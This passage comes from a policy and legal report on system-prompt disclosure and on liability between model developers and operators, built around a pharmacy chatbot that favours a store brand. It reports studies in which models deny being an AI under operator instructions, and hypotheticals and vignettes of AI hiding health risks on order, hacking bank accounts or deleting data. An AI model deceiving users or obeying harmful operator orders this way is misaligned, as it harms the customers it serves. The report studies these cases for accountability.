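The most popular format was the full text, at 27%, followed by a summary at 23%. The paper's overview describes these as shares of participants, but they appear to be shares of choices, since each person could pick formats for several moments. The preferred format depended on the moment, with the full text getting 47.2% of choices for a settings page and a summary getting 39.3% for the start of a new chat. This suggests that the pharmacy's customer would want a sentence or two when the chat opens and a link to the full text.

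The survey sample limits how far these figures apply to the pharmacy. Some 44% of participants used AI at least daily and another 46.8% used it weekly, and their average self-rating for knowledge of AI was 62 out of 100. Many of the chain's customers have never thought about how a chatbot works, so probably fewer than 43% of them know about system prompts. It is harder to guess whether they would want more disclosure or less. Ticking a box in a survey also takes less effort than reading a prompt, and about half the people who saw a "Sponsored" link in Tang and colleagues' experiment didn't notice it.

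One participant wrote, "To me this is all about who is assigning the prompts." The survey offered many kinds of information about a prompt's contents but didn't test whether people could work out which company had written the prompt.

### What each design would tell the customer

Suppose the chain's prompt contains the order to recommend the store brand and not to discuss competitors' prices.

| Design | What the customer would learn | What could still mislead |
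|---|---|---|
| Full text | The exact order | The catalog or a filter may matter more |
| Summary | That the chain promotes its own products, if the summary mentions it | The chain decides what to leave out |
| Notice that the operator restricted or steered the answer | That the chain ruled out price comparisons | The model might have given the same answer anyway |
| Change log | When the chain added the order | The model may have changed in the same week |
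| Confidential access for auditors | Only what the auditors announce | The auditors may have looked for other problems |
| Technical attestation | That an auditor examined the same setup that is now running | The setup may still be unfair |

Neumann and colleagues favor disclosure in tiers. They suggest a "prompt card" that explains what the instructions do, why, and for whom, and covers every company that contributed to the product. A very short guide for ordinary users would sit above it. Their sample guide begins, "This prompt guides me to prioritize safety". This is easy to read, but it is written in the chatbot's voice and doesn't mention who wrote the prompt. A pharmacy customer who read a similar sentence about store brands could still mistake the preference for the model's own. "Our pharmacy tells this assistant to recommend our brand" is about as short and names the responsible company.

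A notice about hidden instructions could appear permanently or only beside the affected answers. The second option is more informative but harder, because it requires determining whether the instructions changed an answer. The software could put every question to the model twice, once without the instructions, and show the notice if the answers differed. This would roughly double the computing cost, and some notices would be false alarms because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. A permanent notice avoids these problems but is easier to ignore.

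The chain could also let customers turn off the store-brand preference. A suspicious customer could then ask for the cheapest allergy tablet with the preference on and off and compare the answers, which is a rough version of the removal test. About 79% of Neumann and colleagues' participants wanted some influence over system prompts, though only 8.3% wanted to edit them freely.

A change log helps when a chatbot suddenly behaves differently. Neumann and colleagues propose that companies record what changed, when, why and who approved it. If xAI had published such a log in May 2025, outsiders could have compared its entries with the "unauthorized modification" the company announced. Few customers would read a log themselves, but others can summarize it for them. Willison built a public archive that checks Anthropic's pages every day and summarizes each change in a few lines. He has an OpenAI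 model write the summaries because he doesn't trust Claude to summarize instructions that might affect its opinions.

### Access for auditors and proof of what is running

Regulators could read prompts that companies don't want to publish. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out commitments for meeting the EU AI Act, already provides for this. Signatories that develop the most capable models must give the EU's AI Office a report that includes "the system prompt". Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral as signatories, and xAI as having signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains this commitment. Meta declined to sign. OpenAI and Google therefore have to give the AI Office prompts that they don't publish.

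A model can run with many prompts, and the Code doesn't specify which one it refers to. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, argues that it must refer to the prompts for all of the signatory's own products, because these can differ in important ways. For example, Grok 4's chat prompt included an instruction to take a nonpartisan approach to certain political questions, but its API prompt did not.

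Chan thinks the Code probably doesn't extend to prompts that other companies write. A developer can't foresee them before it releases a model, and most operators have no reason to sign the Code. The AI Office would therefore see the instructions for ChatGPT but not those for the pharmacy's assistant. Officials would also read instructions for a narrower purpose than the customer would. The reports are meant to help them judge whether a developer is controlling large-scale dangers, such as help with weapons or a loss of human control, not to address problems like an overpriced tablet.

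Officials also need to know whether the prompts they receive are the ones in use. Chan suggests that they ask the company, compare the text with leaked prompts (which may be unreliable), and request records of how the company prevents unauthorized changes. All three methods require officials to trust either the company or the source of a leak.

Technical attestation would provide stronger evidence. Camargo proposes running the model on secure hardware that signs a record of what it has loaded. The record contains hashes, short codes that a program computes from a file and that change if anyone alters a single word of it. In simplified form, the signed record is

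*R* = Sign(*H*(model), *H*(steering rules), *H*(sampling settings), *H*(program code), time),

where *H* is the hash. This formula leaves out the system prompt, but Camargo also describes a "deployment manifest" that includes hashes of the prompt and of the retrieval setup.

An auditor would read the pharmacy chain's prompt, compute its hash and check that it matched the hash in the signed record. If the chain later added a line about store brands, the hash would change, and the auditor would know to review the prompt again. A system like this could have revealed in July 2025 that Grok was running instructions missing from xAI's public collection. Applying it to a shop's product catalog would be awkward, though, because the catalog may change every day for legitimate reasons.

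Camargo stresses that attestation proves only which setup ran, not whether that setup is neutral or fair. The auditor would still need the removal test, as with a log.

### Training the model to disclose

An operator can leave a label off its website, so some researchers want disclosure to come from the model. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model should always admit to being an AI when someone directly asks. Users could still role-play. A companion chatbot could answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?", which the researchers count as a question about a role, but not to "Are you a human?"

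They tested six models in text, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Kimi K2 Thinking. Each model was asked 20 versions of the question under each of 35 system prompts, with ten repeats, for 7,000 trials per model. Only a clear statement that the model was an AI counted as disclosure, so evasive replies counted as failures.

When the prompt described the model as a helpful assistant, every model except EVI, from the voice-AI company Hume, disclosed that it was an AI nearly every time. Giving the model a human persona, such as a 20-year-old woman named Jane, cut the rate to under 50% in most models. With an added instruction not to say that it was an AI, every model's rate fell below 1.5%. The researchers then put "Always disclose you are AI when asked" at the start of these prompts, but the rate stayed below 25%.

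These models are older than the best ones now, and the researchers asked only one question per conversation, in English. Newer models may be harder to override, particularly those whose developers train them never to deny being an AI. But in the models they tested, a one-sentence instruction was enough to defeat the approach, which contradicts one advantage Gausen and colleagues claim for it, that operators can't remove it. They recommend training models specifically against such instructions, or building filters into the model's service that detect the question and correct the answer.

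Admitting to being an AI wouldn't tell the pharmacy's customer who chose the store brand. But a developer could extend the idea by training its models to answer truthfully, without having to recite the prompt, when someone asks whether the company running the chatbot has told it what to recommend. This would probably be harder to protect than the admission of being an AI, because the truthful answer varies by operator and sometimes the operator has given no such instruction.

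### What the law requires

Existing legal disclosure duties mostly cover facts other than hidden instructions, or require disclosure to people other than users. From August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems for direct contact with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. A label that reads "AI assistant" would satisfy this duty without mentioning store brands. Gausen and colleagues write that neither this law nor California's bot law gives much guidance on what reliable disclosure should look like during a conversation.

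The Act's separate rules for developers of general-purpose models took effect earlier, on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission could start enforcing them on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code of Practice is part of these rules, so the information disclosed under it goes to officials.

The Act also bans some manipulative and deceptive techniques. Camargo doubts that subtle steering would automatically break this ban, because it applies only when a technique distorts people's behavior and causes certain kinds of harm. The ban would be hard to apply if customers each lost a few dollars on tablets, even if millions of them did.

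In the United States, an executive order of July 2025 on "woke AI" covers only language models that federal agencies buy, so it does not apply to a chatbot on a pharmacy's website. It requires ideological neutrality, but makes an exception for partisan judgments that the user asks for or can readily see. A vendor can show the government buyer that it is open about such judgments by disclosing its system prompt, specifications, test results or other documents. The disclosure does not have to include the system prompt.

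The closest legal model for the customer's problem comes from social media. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain in plain language, in their terms and conditions, the main criteria they use to recommend content and any options users have to change those criteria. Camargo suggests a similar duty for chatbots but doesn't claim that the existing one covers them. The pharmacy chain would have to state something like "Our assistant favors our own brand and does not compare other shops' prices," but it could keep the wording of its prompt private. The weakness of putting this in the terms and conditions is that hardly anyone reads them before buying allergy tablets.

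Camargo also draws on US advertising guidance, which says that people who endorse a product should disclose business ties that could affect how consumers take the endorsement. This fits the flight-booking assistant in Wu and colleagues' experiment well, because travelers can't see that an airline pays a commission. It fits the pharmacy less well, because customers already know that a shop profits from its own brand. They may not know that the shop told the assistant not to mention cheaper products.

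### Arguments for secrecy

Most participants in Neumann and colleagues' survey accepted the security argument for keeping prompts secret, and it has some merit. A user who can read a chatbot's safeguards can look for gaps in them, and some detailed safety rules contain dangerous information. But people often manage to extract prompts anyway, so secrecy mainly hides prompts from users who don't try. A company can also withhold only the sensitive passages. An instruction to recommend the store brand doesn't protect anyone from an attack, so the chain could disclose it while keeping its rules on overdoses private.

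Trade secrets are a better reason for withholding the full text of the instructions than for withholding their effect. The chain may have spent months finding wording that makes its assistant accurate and pleasant, and a competitor could easily copy it. A notice about store brands would not reveal that wording. If the chain also objects to the notice, what it wants to hide is probably valuable because customers would act on it. The arguments for secrecy that survey participants accepted least were protecting brands and avoiding legal liability.

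Full disclosure can give users too much to read. The nine Anthropic prompts that Neumann and colleagues collected averaged 11,714 characters, or around 2,000 words, and few people would read that much before asking a question. A summary is shorter, but it lets the company choose what to emphasize. The tiered disclosure that Neumann and colleagues recommend is a reasonable compromise, provided that users can also check the summary against the full text.

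Political misuse of published prompts worried 40% of the participants. Opponents could quote one line out of context, or a government could demand changes to instructions it disliked. Hidden prompts can be misused politically too. Camargo imagines a state ordering chatbot companies to favor official views on certain subjects, which would be easier to get away with if nobody could see the instructions. Still, selective quotation is a real risk. In July 2025, NPR blamed the "MechaHitler" posts on a line in Grok's public prompt, while xAI's tests pointed to other lines. People tend to blame the text they can see, so publishing one layer of instructions may draw attention away from the rest.

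### Whether disclosure would correct the mistake

Nobody appears to have tested whether any of these designs helps people attribute a chatbot's behavior to the right company. The closest evidence is mixed. Horstmann and Krämer's participants held a robot less responsible for its insults when they knew a programmer had written them, but this knowledge hardly changed how much they liked the robot. One of Yun and colleagues' participants still called the chatbot the mastermind after seeing its hidden strategy. Labels and a warning helped Salvi and colleagues' book buyers spot sponsored books, but nobody asked the buyers who was responsible for the promotion.

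Correspondence bias is another reason for doubt, because people often assume that words reflect the speaker's attitude even when they know someone else assigned them. Users may also misjudge what an instruction does. Neumann and colleagues cite research by Karny and colleagues suggesting that ordinary users can't yet tell how a system prompt affects a chatbot. For example, a customer who reads "be warm and concise" may wrongly blame that line for an answer that left out a cheaper product.

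An experiment could settle much of this by adding disclosure to the comparison of prompted and trained slants suggested earlier. Participants would see the full prompt, a one-sentence notice or no disclosure, and the prompt would always contain the store-brand instruction. A good disclosure would lead people to blame the pharmacy when the instruction caused the slant, but not when the model would have given the same answers without it. A notice that made people blame the pharmacy in both cases would replace one misattribution with another. To recognize a slant that came from training, people would probably need information that isn't in the prompt, such as how often the model recommends the store brand without the instruction.

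## Who answers for harm when the layers conflict

Even a customer who knew which layer had produced an answer might not know who should pay for the harm it caused. Suppose a customer with high blood pressure asks the pharmacy's assistant for a hay fever remedy. The assistant recommends a store-brand tablet containing a decongestant, which can raise blood pressure, and doesn't mention the risk. The customer takes it for a week and ends up in the hospital.

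### Causing harm, deserving blame and having to pay

*Causal responsibility* is about what made the harm happen, *moral responsibility* is about who deserves blame, and *legal responsibility* is about who has to pay for the harm or put it right. A company can bear one of these without the others.

Lawyers often test for causation by asking whether the harm would have happened "but for" a particular act, which is the removal test under another name. Suppose the chain's prompt tells the assistant to keep product information short, and the assistant then omits the warning in 90% of conversations like this one. Without that line it omits the warning in 5%, and a more cautious model with the same line does so in 10%. In the notation used earlier, with *m*′ for the more cautious model, the effects of the instruction and of the model are

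*r*(*m*, *s*) − *r*(*m*, 0) = 90 − 5 = 85 points

*r*(*m*, *s*) − *r*(*m*′, *s*) = 90 − 10 = 80 points.

These add up to 165 points, more than the 90 to be explained, because most of the omissions happen only when the instruction is present and the model follows it in this way. The test can show that the chain and the developer both contributed to the harm, but it can't divide the harm between them. A court that needs percentages has to consider something else, such as how each company should have behaved.

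Blame depends partly on what people knew and intended. An employee who shortened a chatbot's answers to fit a phone screen deserves less blame than one who wanted to hide a risk, even if both wrote the same instruction with the same effect. Legal liability is different, because a company can be liable even when nobody there deserves blame, and some bad behavior is legal. A shop that steers customers toward a more expensive tablet without lying may well be acting legally.

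### Control, foresight and benefit

Arguments about who should answer for a harm often depend on who controlled the behavior, who could have foreseen the result and who benefited. Control and foresight matter most for blame. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) cites the psychologist Alicke's theory that people judge blame by whether someone acted freely, how much the act contributed to the outcome, and whether the person wanted or expected it. Benefit matters more for deciding who pays compensation, since a company that profits from an activity can insure against the injuries the activity causes and add the cost to its prices.

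The table applies these grounds to three versions of the pharmacy's problem.

| What happened | Control | Foresight | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chain breaks the developer's rules by telling the model, falsely, that a pharmacist checks every order | Mostly the chain | The chain knew the claim was false | Mostly the chain, which saves on pharmacists |
| The developer's rules permit the store-brand instruction | The chain chose it and the developer allowed it | Both could expect some customers to overpay | The chain earns more per tablet and the developer collects usage fees |
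| The chain orders the model to hide the risk, and the model obeys when it should have refused | Both | The chain certainly, the developer if its tests had shown such failures | Both |

A pharmacy chain that deploys a chatbot has the least excuse when it deceives the developer as well as the customer. If the chain falsely tells the model that a pharmacist checks every order, the model might reasonably leave out a warning, as a new employee might. The developer could still have foreseen that some operators lie and trained the model to mention serious risks anyway, but that is a smaller failing than the chain's lie.

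When the rules permit an instruction, the developer can't plausibly call it misuse. OpenAI's rules include an example of a store that promotes its own products, so OpenAI has considered that kind of instruction and allowed it. The chain still chose to apply it to its own customers, who never agreed to the developer's rules. The chain should therefore bear most of the responsibility for the overpriced tablet, and the developer some.

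Suppose instead that the chain orders the assistant to hide the decongestant from anyone who mentions high blood pressure. Anthropic says operators may not turn Claude against users' basic interests, so Claude should refuse. If Claude obeys, the chain is no less to blame for the order, just as a burglar is no less guilty because the alarm was broken. The developer's share of the blame depends on what it knew. If its own tests showed the model following such orders one time in five, the developer chose to release it anyway. If thorough testing found nothing, the failure looks more like an accident.

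### How mock jurors move the blame

In American injury cases, juries often assign each party a percentage of the fault, and a judge converts the percentages into money. An AI system can't be one of those parties, because the law doesn't treat it as a person. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to the fault jurors would otherwise assign to it. They recruited 199 Americans online and asked each to judge two of four invented accidents: a fake kidnapping call using a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript, and the deletion of a business's data.

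In the experiment's first phase, participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. In the second, participants learned that an AI can't legally be at fault and divided the fault again among the other three. In the third, they learned some of the rules courts use to turn fault into compensation and divided the fault once more, while a calculator showed how much each party would pay or receive.

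Of the 190 participants who passed a reading check for both of their accidents, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. They did this more often for the leaked manuscript (40%) and the lost data (37%), which the researchers had written so that the company helped cause the harm, than for the kidnapping call (16%) and the weight-loss plan (10%), which they had not. One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting the data and none to the company, which "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another blamed the AI less for revealing the manuscript because "it is up to the deployer to teach it that". The amount of blame people gave the AI in the experiment was only weakly correlated (about 0.1) with how much of a mind they saw in the AI systems they used every day, so people can evidently blame an AI without thinking it has much of an inner life.

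Three participants initially divided the fault for the leaked manuscript in exactly the same way, but they reassigned the AI's 15% differently.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Participant 167, afterward | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Participant 099, afterward | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Participant 033, afterward | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

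Participant 167 reassigned all of the AI's fault to the company. Participant 099 kept the other parties' shares in proportion, and participant 033 assigned more fault to the victim and the user and less to the company.

Nguyen and colleagues call fault that ends up with the victim or the user "blame leakage" and measure it in two ways. The broader measure counts any increase in either party's share beyond a small allowance for rounding. It found leakage in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, or 73%. The narrower measure first scales up everyone's original share to fill the gap:

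expected share = 100 × original share / (100 − AI's share).

For the victim in the table, this gives 100 × 10 / 85 ≈ 11.8%. Only an increase beyond the expected share counts as leakage, so participant 033 counts and participant 099 does not. By this measure, fault leaked in 26 of 95 judgments, or 27%. (Two judgments had given the AI all of the fault, which left nothing to scale up.)

The 73% figure is alarming only to someone who thinks the company should absorb all of the AI's fault. Nguyen and colleagues use that view as a benchmark but don't fully endorse it. The 27% figure is better evidence that some people assign more blame to the victim or the user when they can no longer blame the AI. Some of that 27% may still be ordinary inconsistency, since people don't always give the same percentages twice.

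Leakage could be especially costly for the pharmacy's customer, who is both the user and the victim. Some American states deny victims any compensation if they were even slightly at fault, and others deny it if their share of the fault reaches about half. If a juror in one of these states shifted a few percentage points of blame from the AI to the customer, perhaps for not reading the packet, the customer could lose the whole award.

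The experiment can't show how jurors would divide fault between the pharmacy chain and the model's developer, because it treats the two as a single party. Nguyen and colleagues reason that such companies can settle the division between themselves by contract. Combining them is sensible in a study of what victims receive, but it doesn't test whether jurors can distinguish an operator's choices from a developer's. A juror who learned that another company had trained the model might shift the AI's fault to that company rather than to the customer, or might blame the chain less.

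### When a developer enters the story

Carro and Lagnado tested the effect of adding a developer, although their story had a user and no operator. British and American participants read about an AI that hacked bank accounts, then rated from 0 to 100 how far each party had caused the losses. When the user only asked the AI to make money and the AI chose to hack, participants gave the AI 80 and the user 42. In a later experiment, when the user ordered the hacking, they gave the user 82 and the AI 62. People seem to have held the party that chose the harmful method most responsible. If they judge companies the same way, the chain should get most of the blame for an explicit order to hide a risk and less for a vague order to keep answers short.

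Another group read versions that included the AI's developer. In the version where the user only asked for money, the developer had skipped safety tests. In the version where the user ordered the hacking, the developer had tested the AI, learned that it could attack banks and released it anyway. Participants rated the developer as a major cause in both versions. Ratings of the user were lower than in the stories without a developer. The drop was clear for the user who had only asked for money and less clear for the one who had ordered the hacking. Ratings of the AI hardly changed. Participants rated each party on its own scale, so they could rate the developer highly without lowering the user's rating.

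Describing the AI as two parts had a similar effect. When the story divided it into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out, the causal rating of the user who had only asked for money fell from 51 to 25. The rating of the user who had ordered the hacking showed no such drop.

The size of these effects is uncertain because the comparisons are between groups recruited for separate experiments, and some of the stories also differed in other ways. The pattern still matters for companies that share responsibility for a chatbot. A pharmacy chain could make itself look less responsible by pointing to the developer, the search tool and the filter, as long as it had not explicitly ordered the harm. And if ratings of the AI stay the same when a developer is added to the story, telling people about the company behind a model may not stop them from blaming "the AI".

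### An airline's chatbot and a missing developer

The best-known ruling on a company's chatbot comes from a small-claims dispute in Canada. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It replied that customers who had already traveled could still apply within 90 days of their ticket's issue date. The reply linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights, applied within the 90 days and got no refund.

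Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), called this "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had to take reasonable care to ensure its information was accurate and not misleading. It also found that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

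Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked. The law firm McMillan points out in *A Word of Caution* that it is unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all, so the wrong answer could have come from a language model or from an old script, which was apparently the source of Olive's stories about its mother. The tribunal didn't need to know, because it reasoned that a company is responsible to customers for what appears on its website, whichever layer produced it. No model developer took part in the case, so the tribunal didn't decide whether Air Canada could recover the damages from one. As Business Law Today notes, the ruling also didn't come from a court, so its influence depends on whether judges find it persuasive.

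The same reasoning would probably help a pharmacy customer if the assistant had falsely said that the store brand was the cheapest tablet in town. It would help less if the assistant had said that the store brand was the cheapest *it* could offer, because that statement is true and the customer would have to argue that not mentioning other shops was misleading.

No court appears to have ruled in a case where a chatbot's developer and its operator blamed each other. Carro and Lagnado mention lawsuits that families have brought over the suicides of two teenagers, one of whom had confided in a Character.AI chatbot and the other in ChatGPT, but those families sued companies that had both created and run the chatbots. A closer example is *Battle v. Microsoft*, a 2023 lawsuit that Nguyen and colleagues cite, because Microsoft's Bing chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. In October 2024, the court paused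 that case for arbitration, a private process that may never produce a public decision.

### New rules in Europe and Colorado

The EU AI Act gives companies different duties depending on their role. Roughly, a *provider* develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system in its work. The pharmacy chain would be a deployer if it bought a finished assistant from a software company. If it built the assistant on a licensed model and offered it under its own name, it could also be the assistant's provider, while the model's developer would be the model's provider. "Deployer" therefore only roughly matches "operator". Regulators can fine companies that neglect their duties, but the Act doesn't give an injured customer a claim for compensation.

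Compensation falls under other laws, including the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault. The directive extends these rules to AI and other software, as the law firm Covington (2025) explains. Its preamble treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, according to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024). The pharmacy chain would probably count as the manufacturer of its assistant and the model developer as the manufacturer of a component. If two or more companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim full compensation from any of them.

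A customer who was hospitalized would have a much better chance under the directive than one who overpaid for a tablet. The directive covers harms such as injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not overpaying. Even the injured customer would have to persuade a court that the missing warning was a defect in the software and not merely bad information.

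The answers alone don't show which layer produced them, but the directive could also help with this. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), courts will be able to order companies to disclose evidence and present it understandably. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove. A judge could therefore make the chain hand over its prompt and explain it. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the product's release, but *EU Product Liability Directive 101* notes that this defense fails if the cause was a software update within the manufacturer's control. A developer whose update made the assistant careless about warnings could not rely on the earlier model having been safe.

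The directive covers only products that reach the market or enter service after December 8, 2026, and EU countries must write it into national law by December 9. In late summer, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve more had prepared drafts, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. An assistant the chain launched before December 9 would start out under the old rules.

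Colorado is one of the few places with a statute on dividing fault between developers and deployers. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. If such a decision leads to a claim of illegal discrimination, the court must assign the developer and the deployer their shares of the fault. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer had intended, marketed, configured or agreed to.

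The statute wouldn't cover the pharmacy's sales pitch, because it excludes advertising and product recommendations. But suppose the chain also used its assistant to rank job applicants, with an instruction to mark down anyone who had taken several years off work. If this illegally disadvantaged women, a court would have to ask how much of the fault lay in the instruction and how much in the model. The removal test addresses a similar question, but a court would also consider what each company should have done.

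Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026) reports that the governor signed a narrower replacement for the state's 2024 AI act on May 14, 2026, and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027 if the attorney general finishes the required rules by then. The rules were still in draft at a public hearing on October 26. The attorney general's office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects that this promise is not binding. xAI had sued over the 2024 act, and a federal court suspended enforcement in April. According to the National Law Review, the replacement law makes many of xAI's claims moot.

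A second Colorado law with the same start date requires chatbot operators to disclose that users are dealing with an AI and prohibits presenting a chatbot's output as equivalent to a licensed professional's services, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page. If the law covers shop-assistant chatbots, a pharmacy chain that presented "Rosie" as a pharmacist would be breaking it and, very likely, the model developer's rules too.

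### Contracts the customer never sees

Developers and operators also divide the risk in advance through usage policies, which set conditions for access to the model. If the pharmacy chain breaks those conditions, the developer can suspend its account and later argue that the chain caused the harm by misusing the model. Colorado's statute exempts technology that answers consumers' questions or makes recommendations if nobody intends it for important decisions and a usage policy prohibits that use. A developer whose policy banned using the model for hiring decisions would have a strong defense if the chain used it to rank applicants anyway.

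An *indemnity clause* is one company's promise to cover another's losses. Suppose a court awards the injured customer $100,000 and makes the developer and the chain each liable for the full amount. The customer collects from the developer, which is easier to find and certain to have the money. If the chain had agreed to indemnify the developer, it would have to repay the developer the $100,000, even if a jury would have put 40% of the fault on the developer.

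An indemnity doesn't change the $100,000 the customer receives, but it does affect how careful each company is. A developer that can send every bill to its operators has less reason to fix a model that obeys dangerous orders, and a chain with an indemnity from its developer has less reason to check its own prompt. The company that gives an indemnity may also be unable to pay. A small pharmacy might promise to cover a developer's losses and go bankrupt at the first large claim.

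Nguyen and colleagues assume that companies are well placed to negotiate these terms. This is plausible for a national pharmacy chain, but a single shop that signs up for a model online will probably have to accept the developer's standard contract.

Lawmakers have limited some of these arrangements. Colorado's statute voids clauses that make one company pay for the other's part in illegal discrimination, except to protect a developer that met its documentation duties and whose tool the deployer used in an unintended way. The EU's directive lets a small or very small company that makes a software component agree with the manufacturer of the final product that the manufacturer won't seek reimbursement from it. This could protect a startup that supplied the pharmacy's search tool, but hardly a company the size of OpenAI.

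### Whom the customer should be able to sue

The customer knows the pharmacy chain's name and may not know of any other company involved. The chain chose the model, wrote the instruction and took the money, and it can correct its prompt within minutes. Holding it liable for everything its assistant does would give it a reason to test the assistant before customers use it, and *Moffatt* shows how simple such a case can be. But the chain can't retrain the model or see messages the developer adds, and it may not learn of an update until something goes wrong. Under the same rule, a small shop could have to pay for a fault it had no way to find.

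The developer is better placed to find and fix a fault in training, and one repair protects the customers of every product that uses the model. The developer can also spread the cost of injuries over millions of users. Nguyen and colleagues quote California's Justice Traynor, who argued in 1944 that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and treat them as "a cost of doing business". Yet a developer can't read every operator's prompt in advance. If it had to pay for whatever operators did with its model, it would probably restrict them heavily, and operators would have less reason to be careful. A company that releases open weights couldn't even cut off an operator that misused them.

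Comparing the chatbot to an employee doesn't settle the choice. Employers generally have to answer for an employee's mistakes at work. Nguyen and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania case in which a court added the employee's 19% of the fault to the employer's 45%, and they suggest that a company deploying an AI could likewise take on the AI's share. But the pharmacy's assistant resembles a temporary worker whom an agency trained and a shop directs, so it isn't obvious whether the developer or the pharmacy is the employer.

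Under *joint and several liability*, the customer could recover the full amount from either company and leave them to divide the cost. Nguyen and colleagues propose this for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. The great advantage is that the customer wouldn't have to prove which layer caused the harm. The companies are much better placed to argue about that because they have the prompts, test results and logs. The objection is that a company with very little of the fault can end up paying nearly everything. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, a defendant with 1% of the fault owes $99,000 of a $100,000 loss because the one with 98% has less money.

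Jurors who know about such a rule might also invent a little fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. The last phase of the experiment tested this with four rules that have sharp thresholds, including joint and several liability. Learning the rule made participants only about 4 percentage points more likely to end on the side of the threshold that favored the victim. Few crossed a threshold, and those who did never mentioned the money. One participant, who had learned that victims with half the fault get nothing, lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49% and called it "a small adjustment".

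Joint liability seems most justified for serious injuries, because an injured person shouldn't lose compensation over a question that only the companies can answer. A company with little fault may have to pay more than its share, but it can at least seek repayment from the other company and insure against not getting it. A simpler remedy is enough for an overpriced tablet. The pharmacy chain sold it, knows what its own prompt says about competitors' prices, and can refund the difference.
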